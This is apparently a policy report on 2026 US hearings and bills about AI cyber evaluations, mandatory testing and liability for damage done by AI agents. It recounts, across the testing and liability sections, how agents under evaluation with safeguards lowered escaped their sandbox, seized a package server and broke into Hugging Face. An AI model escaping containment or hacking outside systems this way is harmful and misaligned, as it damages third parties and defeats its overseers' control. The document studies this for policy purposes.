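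He also wanted several kinds of evaluation, because each measures something different. An automated benchmark is easy to repeat with every new model. In *red-teaming*, experts try to get a model to misbehave, and can follow up on anything odd. An *uplift study* compares how well people do a task with and without a model, which is the only direct way to find out how much the model would help a novice criminal. Plummer's requirement would depend on this work, since a developer could meet it with an easy test unless somebody sets the standard.

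### What a cyber evaluation measures

A cyber evaluation measures how far a model gets with a hacking task under fixed conditions, such as the tools it has and the number of attempts. The simplest tasks have one right answer, which a program can check. For example, evaluators may hide a password that the model can read only by exploiting a flaw.

A cyber range, such as the 32-step one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests whether a model can link many such tasks together. Evaluators can score a model on it by the average number of steps it completes or by how often it finishes the whole attack. These scores can give very different impressions. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model has the same chance of success at every step and stops at its first failure:

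| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

This arithmetic ignores that real agents can retry and that some steps are much harder than others, but it shows how modest gains in reliability can turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that usually does. An official who looked only at completed attacks would see little cause for concern in the first model and might be unprepared for the third.

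The two Chinese open-weight models that AISI tested on this range, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, got no further than Claude Opus 4.5. Closed models had gone further by then. Meserole told Congress that a version of GPT-5.5 had recently solved a complex AISI range. It also had the highest success rate per token over a set of autonomous tasks. Developers measure a model's work in *tokens*, which are small units of text, and usually charge by the token, so this score reflects cost as well as ability.

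Cost matters because an attacker can try again. A model that finishes 19 percent of its attempts has about an 88 percent chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt cost $46, AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, ten would cost $460.

That calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences, but on a real network it often does. AISI's ranges have no alarms or human defenders. At a well-run bank, the first failed attempt might alert the security team, which could lock the attacker out before the second. Designers also build each range with a route to the end. A real network may have no such route, or it may have an easier one that the range leaves out, such as an employee who gives a password to a convincing caller. A high score therefore shows that a model can carry out a long attack, but not how likely it is to succeed against a particular hospital or power company.

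A model that scores low on a test may still be dangerous, because its abilities can grow afterward without any change to the model itself. Mozilla's engineers found many more flaws with the same Claude model after they built a better harness. A single required test before release would not detect such gains.

Testing can also do harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cyber evaluation. Johnson reports that METR and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another witness on Plummer's panel, attributed this year's agent-led hacks partly to companies deliberately lowering safeguards during tests. Companies did this because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. If Congress required more of these tests without setting rules for the sandboxes, there might be more break-ins.

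An unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so a test shortly before public release would have come too late. Plummer's proposal to let evaluators monitor development inside the companies could help with this problem, depending on what they are allowed to see. Amodei's outline addresses it more directly by requiring an assessment before internal use.

### Voluntary tests and the White House accord

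CAISI tests models only when developers agree. Meserole's testimony cites press coverage of a May 2026 agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI under which the government would review models for national security before public release. The June executive order added classified cyber tests, which are also voluntary for developers. Officials can learn a good deal about a new model through such agreements, but a developer that dislikes the result can release the model anyway.

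Graham's wish to put CAISI into statute made some progress. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It included a longstanding bipartisan bill that would codify CAISI under a director appointed by the commerce secretary (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The two then split the draft into 11 bills. Most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but nothing had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Codification would make it harder for a later administration to close CAISI, but it would not by itself require anyone to hand over a model.

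On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. White says the commitments include independent evaluations and are nonbinding.

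Trump's own term was "morally binding". Krishnan reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut dismissed it at the Senate hearing the next day, saying companies could choose to stop being morally bound. He was right about enforcement, but a public promise still has some value because customers, journalists and shareholders can ask whether a company has kept it, and the Federal Trade Commission can investigate a company that deceives the public about its practices. However, an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft bill, reported two weeks later, would let developers pay their evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result.

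### Bills in Congress

In September 2025, before any of these witnesses spoke, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make testing compulsory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that developers would have to complete before deploying a model. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request or pay steep daily fines. The bill is stricter than what Plummer asked for, but it assigns testing to a government department and would not give private evaluators like METR a right of access.

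The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, relies more on outside organisations. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent bodies to assess developers and their responses to the risks they find, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would also have to write plans for managing severe risks. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, but Trahan was rewriting the bill that month and might proceed without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would add audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

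The newest proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of it on 19 November. The table combines Johnson's summary with the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

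| Provision | What it would do | How it compares with Plummer's request |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Developers publish a framework for their models and enforce it | Tests could form part of a framework |
| Outside checks | Developers set up channels for working with government and third-party researchers on safety and security | Close to the access Plummer wanted |
| Incident reporting | Developers report incidents | Plummer asked for this too |
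| Research disclosure | Developers disclose how they use AI to do research and development autonomously | Would help outsiders follow the pace of development |
| Civil penalties | Developers that break the rules face penalties, with due process | Would make the duties mandatory |
| Emergency authority | The government can stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Goes further |
| State law | States may adopt stronger protections | A separate question |

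Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check it. Plummer's request is based on the same idea. The announcement does not specify which tests a company would have to run or mention legal protection for evaluators.

The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, the day Plummer testified, according to a notice carried by Targeted News Service. Members circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, and this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce the SAFE AI Act in the next one. Both parties have shown interest. In September, ten House members, among them Beyer, Jacobs, Obernolte and Trahan, wrote to House leaders that Congress could not rely on "clearly risky testing protocols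 and self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

A bill's threshold for intervention matters as much as its tests. Under Anthropic's draft, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. A model that had only shown it could break into a company like Hugging Face would probably fall below the threshold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

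### State and European rules

States have moved faster. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which provides for annual audits of frontier developers, shortly before the federal draft of June 2026 appeared. An annual audit can check how a company runs its tests and whether it follows its own rules, but a company may release several models between audits, so audits can complement the testing of each model but not replace it. California also passed a law on AI auditors in 2026. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state recommended further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, to fill what it called a federal gap.

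A federal law could undo some of this. By September, Trahan's office was saying that her package would *federalize* the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with federal rules. Her revised version would override only state laws that are less strict, and the SAFE AI Act would leave states free to go further. Illinois could probably keep its audits under either. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's.

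Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model so that Commission staff or independent experts can evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The case against a requirement

Representative Eric Burlison warned that a rule could take two or three years, and that the technology could be different by then. Graham's testimony gives good support to this warning. Two years before Graham spoke, models could not do most basic cyber tasks. A year later they did them reliably, and by 2025 they were beating people in some competitions. A test that Congress had written into law at the start of that period would have been useless by the end.

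The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) made a related argument in a paper for a House hearing in June. It wanted oversight to focus on material risks and on how people use AI, and it warned against "prescriptive mandates that lock in today's assumptions". Two of the bills are open to that criticism because they rely on a computing threshold, and dangerous models may fall below it as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal chose the same number. Their bill would let the energy secretary propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

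Congress can avoid much of this by leaving the tests and the threshold to an agency, which would have some warning of what to prepare for. Meserole cited researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within a year. The leading models reached around 80 percent, a little less than forecast, but an agency could still have seen from the prediction that it would soon need harder tests.

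Burlison seems right that Congress moves slowly. Eight weeks after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, it was still waiting for a hearing, and Obernolte called the wider effort "a frustratingly slow process". Some of the bill's supporters think Congress can move quickly, and *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that only seven weeks separated the June draft from the introduced bill, but introducing a bill requires no votes. The slow pace of Congress is a better reason to pass a short statute that will not need frequent amendment than to pass none, since waiting would not make the next Congress any faster.

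A harder objection is that if nobody can say what score makes a model too dangerous to release, a compulsory test may delay harmless models and give the public false confidence in others.

Cyber evaluations are less vulnerable to this than most, because a model either gets into a machine or it doesn't. But officials cannot reliably estimate the likely harm from that result. They need much less certainty to require a test and publish a summary than to block a release. Congress could therefore begin with mandatory testing and access, and reserve the power to stop a model for extreme cases, as the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act propose.

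A testing requirement would also need evaluators. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Plummer's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, concedes that no independent private market for checking AI developers exists yet and that one will probably take time to develop. It recommends that the government do the checking first and gradually hand it over to government-approved private assurers. Most of the early work would then fall to bodies like CAISI, so a testing requirement without an appropriation could leave finished models waiting for an evaluator.

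## Liability for damage done by AI agents

A testing requirement is meant to stop a dangerous model before it does damage, while liability law determines who pays afterwards and so gives a company that expects to pay a reason to be careful. At the hearings of 30 September and 2 December 2026, witnesses and senators gave different answers about who should pay when an AI agent breaks into a system.

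Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asked the least of Congress. He told the December panel that the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions". People had built the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, so the law could require those people to take reasonable care, Johnson reported. Chilson wanted agencies to use the powers they already have, chiefly section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. If those powers gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophes, the FTC could define a duty to "reasonably mitigate grave risks from frontier AI", according to White.

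Senator Hawley argued in September that an AI agent is a product and that its maker, like any other manufacturer, should pay for the harm it does. He also wanted prosecutors to be able to charge developers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor at the same hearing, thought existing law covers some of these cases but leaves serious gaps. He told Liu that without new legislation the country would get "a lot of confusing case law".

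### Whose intent counts under the CFAA

Ohm told senators to take the published reports on the break-in and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment" with a confession in it (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Employees who broke into Hugging Face as the agents did would almost certainly have committed that crime. OpenAI could have faced charges too, because a company is generally responsible for crimes its staff commit at work for its benefit.

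Intent is hard to establish when software does the damage. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company cannot blame its agent as it might a disobedient employee. But a prosecutor then has to prove that someone at OpenAI had the intent, and no one there told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Civil claims that treat the agent as an employee run into a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct in such claims only if the employee has committed a tort, a wrong for which the victim can sue.

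Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until a week after it ended. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider charging such hacks under the current CFAA.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He argues that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance, and that later ones are at least "knowing". OpenAI itself had found agents in control of one of its servers two days before it resumed the tests on 7 July, which is good evidence that it knew of a risk. But criminal law usually treats people as causing a result knowingly only if they are practically certain it will happen, and treats consciously taking a serious risk as recklessness.

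One part of the CFAA covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company might fall under it by running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet. However, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access itself was intentional.

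The article's two precedents do not remove this obstacle. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further instructions from him. In 2021 a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update to the cars, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

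Prosecutors may not soon charge companies for unintended damage by their AI agents. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). The executive order of 2 June likewise tells the attorney general to prioritize Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought the Justice Department might still make an example of a company that tested its agents recklessly.

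Victims can already bring civil claims under the CFAA if they have lost at least $5,000, and an investigation on the scale of Hugging Face's would easily cost more than that. But they have to show that the defendant violated the act, so they face the same problem of intent. The act also rules out claims for negligent software design. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested amending the act so that people could sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by their agents. Congress would have to relax both the intent requirement and the bar on negligent design claims to help a company like Hugging Face.

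### Negligence and reasonable care

A negligence claim does not depend on intent. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, said at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October that the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

Courts often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that stopping a cyber evaluation for another week costs the developer $500,000, and a break-in would cost outsiders $10 million. If the chance of a break-in that week is 2 percent, the expected harm is $200,000, and the developer can reasonably continue. At 10 percent the expected harm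 is $1 million, and it should stop.

This arithmetic explains why earlier warnings matter, although juries rarely do it and nobody could have known the true probability in July. Each sign that agents could escape should have raised OpenAI's estimate of the risk, so a decision that was reasonable in May could have been careless by 7 July. Kajunju's point about repeated incidents is therefore stronger in a negligence case than in a criminal one.

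Hugging Face would have a good argument that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. It could say that a careful company would have kept the tests stopped until it understood how the agents had taken over the package server. OpenAI would answer that it had repaired the server and that the agents later got out through a different flaw. That answer seems weak, because agents that had just found one flaw were likely to look for another, and keeping the tests stopped would have prevented the attack whichever flaw they used.

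The claim would be weaker on injury. Many state courts do not let a plaintiff with no prior relationship to the defendant recover purely financial losses in negligence, and it is unclear whether running code on a server or copying its contents counts as damage to property. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face's own security flaws were partly to blame. Most states reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault, so if Hugging Face had lost $2 million and a jury found it 20 percent responsible, it would receive $1.6 million.

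Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared damage done by an AI agent to damage done by a tiger whose owner left its cage unlocked, though he was unsure whether the comparison fits today's models. American courts generally make the owner of an escaped tiger pay for the harm it does even if the cage was securely locked. Under this rule, called *strict liability*, the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

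### Whether a model is a product

Courts also apply strict liability to manufacturers. Someone injured by a product has to show that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The injured person does not have to be a customer, so Hugging Face could in principle sue over an OpenAI model it never bought.

Product law developed around physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information, though some are changing their approach. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed, Dickinson Wright notes. That ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts. An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering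 Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

Even that might not help Hugging Face, because product liability normally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and the model that did most of the attacking was unreleased. Even GPT-5.6 Sol was being run by OpenAI itself during the test. Hugging Face would also have to identify a defect. It could argue that a model is defective if it breaks into outsiders' servers to do well on a test. OpenAI could reply that it had deliberately switched off some safeguards in a version it never meant to sell. Many courts find a design defective only if a reasonable safer design was available, so the parties would argue over much the same evidence as in a negligence case.

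Ohm's own version of strict liability would cover developers and deployers, so it would not depend on a sale. But he reserved it for serious injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. Under his version, the family of a patient who died after an agent crashed a hospital's systems could recover damages without proving what the developer should have done differently. Hugging Face probably could not, since nobody was hurt and a site for sharing models is not obviously critical infrastructure.

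A defendant may be unable to pay a very large judgment, so the October panel discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law for nuclear power. The act requires reactor operators to buy insurance and, after a serious accident, to contribute to a shared fund. In return, it caps what they owe. AI insurers would have far less experience to draw on when setting premiums, and a cap would leave some victims of a catastrophe uncompensated.

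### What the FTC can order

Section 5, Chilson's preferred tool, prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove intent for either. It can demand documents and order a company to stop a practice or adopt a security programme with outside assessments.

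After the break-in, the FTC could argue that OpenAI's containment was so poor that it was unfair. Hugging Face's users had no way to protect themselves from an evaluation they had never heard of. OpenAI would stress the benefits of measuring what its models can do and could question whether the users suffered substantial injury. A deception case would require a misleading public statement by OpenAI about its safeguards.

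The FTC usually can't make a company pay for a first violation of section 5, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. The agency had long used section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover money for consumers, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the section allows only injunctions. Commissioner Mark Meador has urged Congress to restore the power to recover money because the agency can do less for victims without it, PYMNTS reported. Chilson's approach could therefore change how OpenAI runs its tests but leave Hugging Face uncompensated.

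The FTC has also been reluctant to regulate AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers in 2025 that it would wait until problems had occurred (The Record, *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*). In April 2026 he said that it should not become an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Problems have occurred since, and on 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Such an inquiry can end in an order, a settlement or no action.

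### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The most direct test of current law so far is a suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST argues in the suit that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants an injunction to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, but is not seeking damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said that somebody had to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and Nvidia agreed to buy the company (California Political Review, 2026, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

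The suit relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused something else to do so. Because the allegation of causing access fits a case in which a company starts software that then does the hacking, LASST has an easier argument than a federal prosecutor would. LASST still has to prove knowledge. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards.

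LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law's effect may be limited, because OpenAI could accept responsibility for running the agents and still deny knowing what they would do. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST says that, to its knowledge, no AI has hacked LASST.

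LASST's lack of a direct injury could end the case early. Section 502 lets owners of the affected computers sue, so LASST is using the state's unfair competition law, which lets other people challenge illegal business conduct if they have lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter an unlawful practice. LASST may be able to do the same, but the court could spend months on that question before it considers the one about AI agents.

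Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, does not need to show an injury of this kind. He has sued OpenAI, and Altman personally, under a consumer protection theory, according to Dickinson Wright. He wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable. The advertising claim fits consumer law well, but a court may hesitate to let one state set the terms for developing models used everywhere.

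### Hawley's bill

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The table draws on MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. It also includes, for contrast, a House bill that the Washington Examiner described in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

| Proposal | Who would be liable, and for what | Consequence |
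|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage or loss | Liability under the CFAA |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers that lack reasonable safeguards although they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack | Criminal and civil liability; suits by federal and state attorneys general to block the conduct |
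| AI Kill Switch Act | Frontier developers that violate the act, which lets the government shut down dangerous models | Penalties of up to $20 million per violation |

Hawley's bill bases liability on recklessness or a lack of reasonable safeguards, which is more cautious than his slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he describes making companies liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion", which would be harder to prove than ordinary negligence. The duty on developers is closer to negligence, but breaching it could put executives in prison, so courts would probably want Congress to define "reasonable safeguards" with some care. They would also need to know whose recklessness counts, since software has no state of mind.

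The bill would fit another break-in like the one in July much better than the current CFAA does. OpenAI ran the evaluation to measure how well its agents could hack, so it could hardly deny having reason to know. The dispute would be over its sandbox and its decision to resume testing. But the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so Congress could not use the bill to punish anyone for the July break-in.

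A victim could keep damages from a civil suit, whereas penalties under the Kill Switch Act or the proposed SAFE AI Act would normally go to the government. On 7 October a House Democrat published another draft, meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). None of these proposals had become law by early December.

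### Objections to liability

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares Hawley's plan to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in its car. The objection is fair if a criminal tells an agent to rob a bank, although the developer might still be careless in leaving out an obvious safeguard. It doesn't fit the Hugging Face break-in, where nobody outside OpenAI gave the agents their task. A closer comparison would be a test car that drove off the maker's track and hit someone.

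RedState also warns of a chilling effect on development. Defensive research could suffer in particular, because developers afraid of lawsuits might run fewer hacking tests. Hawley's bill could make this worse if a test result became evidence that the developer knew its agent could hack. The words "had reason to know" reduce the problem, since a company could not escape liability by refusing to test. Congress could reduce it further by protecting evaluations in properly isolated sandboxes. Mondaq advises companies to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved them whenever they lower safeguards. Keeping this record is a modest burden and would help a careful company in court.

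Causation was fairly clear in July because OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and later admitted what they had done. It will be harder to prove in other cases. In May an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers linked the attack to OpenAI's agents partly because some package names contained "oai", and OpenAI said it was investigating. A victim with evidence like that needs the developer's logs to prove the link. If several companies have modified an open-weight model before someone connects it to tools, even complete logs may not show whose change caused the harm.

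Developers can also shift part of the cost to customers by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause does not bind an outsider whose system the agent enters, but it may leave a small customer paying for a flaw that only the developer could have fixed.

Republicans on the September panel mostly worried about China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said the United States must keep developing its capabilities to avoid falling behind. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which controls its internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Even if he is right, an American court may find it hard to collect damages from a Chinese developer, in which case American companies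 would bear a cost that some of their rivals avoid. For a break-in like July's, that cost would be small compared with what a leading developer spends on computing. After a catastrophe it could be very large, but without liability the victims would bear large losses themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose administration opposes most new AI rules, has told lawmakers that he also opposes giving AI companies a "liability exemption".

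## What became of the requests, and how far testimony explains it

By early December 2026, none of the eight requests had led to a permanent federal statute. The table lists each request with the rules, promises and bills that come closest to it.

| Request | Who asked, and when | What exists | Before or after the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to strong models for defenders and agencies | Meserole, 4 June 2026; Plummer, 2 December 2026 | Executive order that binds agencies; voluntary for developers | Two days before Meserole |
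| Guardrails on AI-written code for government | Cable, 4 June 2026 | Nothing government-wide | The White House cancelled the nearest requirement four months before |
| A public fund for open-source security | Cable, 4 June 2026 | No fund and no sign of a bill; a CISA guide for agencies | Guide eight weeks after |
| Long-term renewal of the 2015 information-sharing act | Coates and Hansen, 17 December 2025 | Statute, due to expire on 11 December 2026; renewal to 2035 in a pending bill | Two short extensions after |
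| Limits on chips and distillation; support for American open-weight models | Graham, 17 December 2025; Meserole and Cable, 4 June 2026; Gorman, 22 July 2026 | Interim federal rule on rented computing power; pending bills | Rule 11 months after Graham; distillation bill cleared committee before Meserole |
| Reporting of AI incidents | Painter, 30 September 2026; Leiserson and Plummer, 2 December 2026 | CIRCIA, still without its regulation; laws in California and New York; pending bills | Federal and state laws before |
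| Required testing and independent evaluation | Plummer, 2 December 2026 | Voluntary tests and the White House accord; audit law in Illinois; pending bills | All before |
| Liability for damage by AI agents | Ohm, 30 September 2026; Chilson, 2 December 2026 | California law limiting one defence; pending bills | California law before; Hawley's bill one day after Ohm |

Since the first hearings, the federal government has made rules on early access, information sharing and chips. None of them requires a developer to test a model, report an incident or pay for damage. The closest equivalents are state laws.

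Requests that put little burden on developers and taxpayers went furthest. Developers can ignore the order's access framework, and the 2015 act mainly protects companies from lawsuits. Requests to put duties on developers have produced state laws and federal bills, while Cable's proposals on coding guardrails and open-source funding have produced almost nothing. The difference in burden may not be the reason, though, because several of the more demanding requests also came late. At the start of December, Graham and Coates had been waiting 50 weeks and Cable 26, but Painter and Ohm had been waiting only nine, and Plummer had just testified.

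The July break-in at Hugging Face gave the requests on reporting, testing and liability much of their urgency. In mid-September, ten House members wrote to their leaders asking for AI legislation and cited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed about their own incidents, FedScoop reported. They also drew on the independent review of the break-in published on 26 August, according to ExecutiveGov. Painter, whose organisation co-wrote that review, testified to the Senate about two weeks after the letter, so these members had used his evidence before he presented it at a hearing.

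### Three tests of influence

Three signs, each of which can mislead, suggest that testimony shaped a rule: the witness made the request before officials settled the text, the rule includes something specific the witness said, and, in some cases, the drafters say where they got it.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but the weakest evidence that testimony had an effect. On 3 December, the day after Plummer asked for independent evaluators, the White House said that companies in its September accord would hire external auditors by the end of the month. They would also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Plummer testified before this announcement, but the accord already included the promise of an auditor. Plummer also wanted evaluators to have a right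 of access that no company could withdraw.

Witnesses often ask for bills that already exist. Cable named the Securing Open Source Software Act, which dates from 2022. Gorman wanted a law to back the National AI Research Resource. The CREATE AI Act, one of the bills the ten House members asked their leaders to advance, would provide one. If either bill passes, its sponsors will have proposed the idea before the witness asked for it.

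A match between testimony and legislation is stronger evidence of influence when the detail is unusual. A shared 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would be weak evidence, because CIRCIA and New York's law already use 72 hours. An odd number or a new definition would be stronger. Even a good match can have another explanation. Ohm told senators on 30 September that people should be able to sue developers and deployers over hacks by their agents, and Hawley's bill, announced the next day, covers developers and operators. But Hawley chaired that hearing and had argued for changing the CFAA, so he probably held it to build support for a bill he had already drafted.

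The same thing happened on a smaller scale in December 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee's record shows that Representative Thanedar called for a ten-year renewal of the 2015 act in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. Coates and Hansen supported long-term renewal when he later asked them about it. He did not get the idea from them, though their answers may have helped him persuade colleagues.

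Credit from the drafters would be the most direct evidence that testimony influenced a rule, but politicians have more reason to thank a friendly witness than to mention a lobbyist. Much advice is also missing from the public record. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House staff privately in April 2026, for example, so a company may have influenced a rule even if its testimony came too late to do so. A search of hearing testimony alone would also miss requests made at the House Oversight roundtable that month, where Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, urged the government to "seriously fund AI safety research", AP reported.

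### An order drafted before the June hearing

The testimony on 4 June came too late to explain Executive Order 14409, the order on frontier models. Trump had been due to sign an earlier version two weeks earlier, on 21 May, and Lennett describes the two texts as nearly identical.

Graham's testimony of December 2025 came early enough that it could have influenced the order, but the order matches it only loosely. He wanted Congress to give CAISI a basis in statute. The order instead relies mainly on the NSA and gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consulting role. Graham had praised the intelligence agencies' expertise, which fits the choice of the NSA, but the White House would have known about that expertise without him. The new Treasury clearinghouse somewhat resembles the formal channels he wanted. Soon after Graham testified, however, Meserole advised against "standing up new institutions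 from scratch".

The text of the order on the White House website credits no hearing or witness. That means little, because executive orders seldom do.

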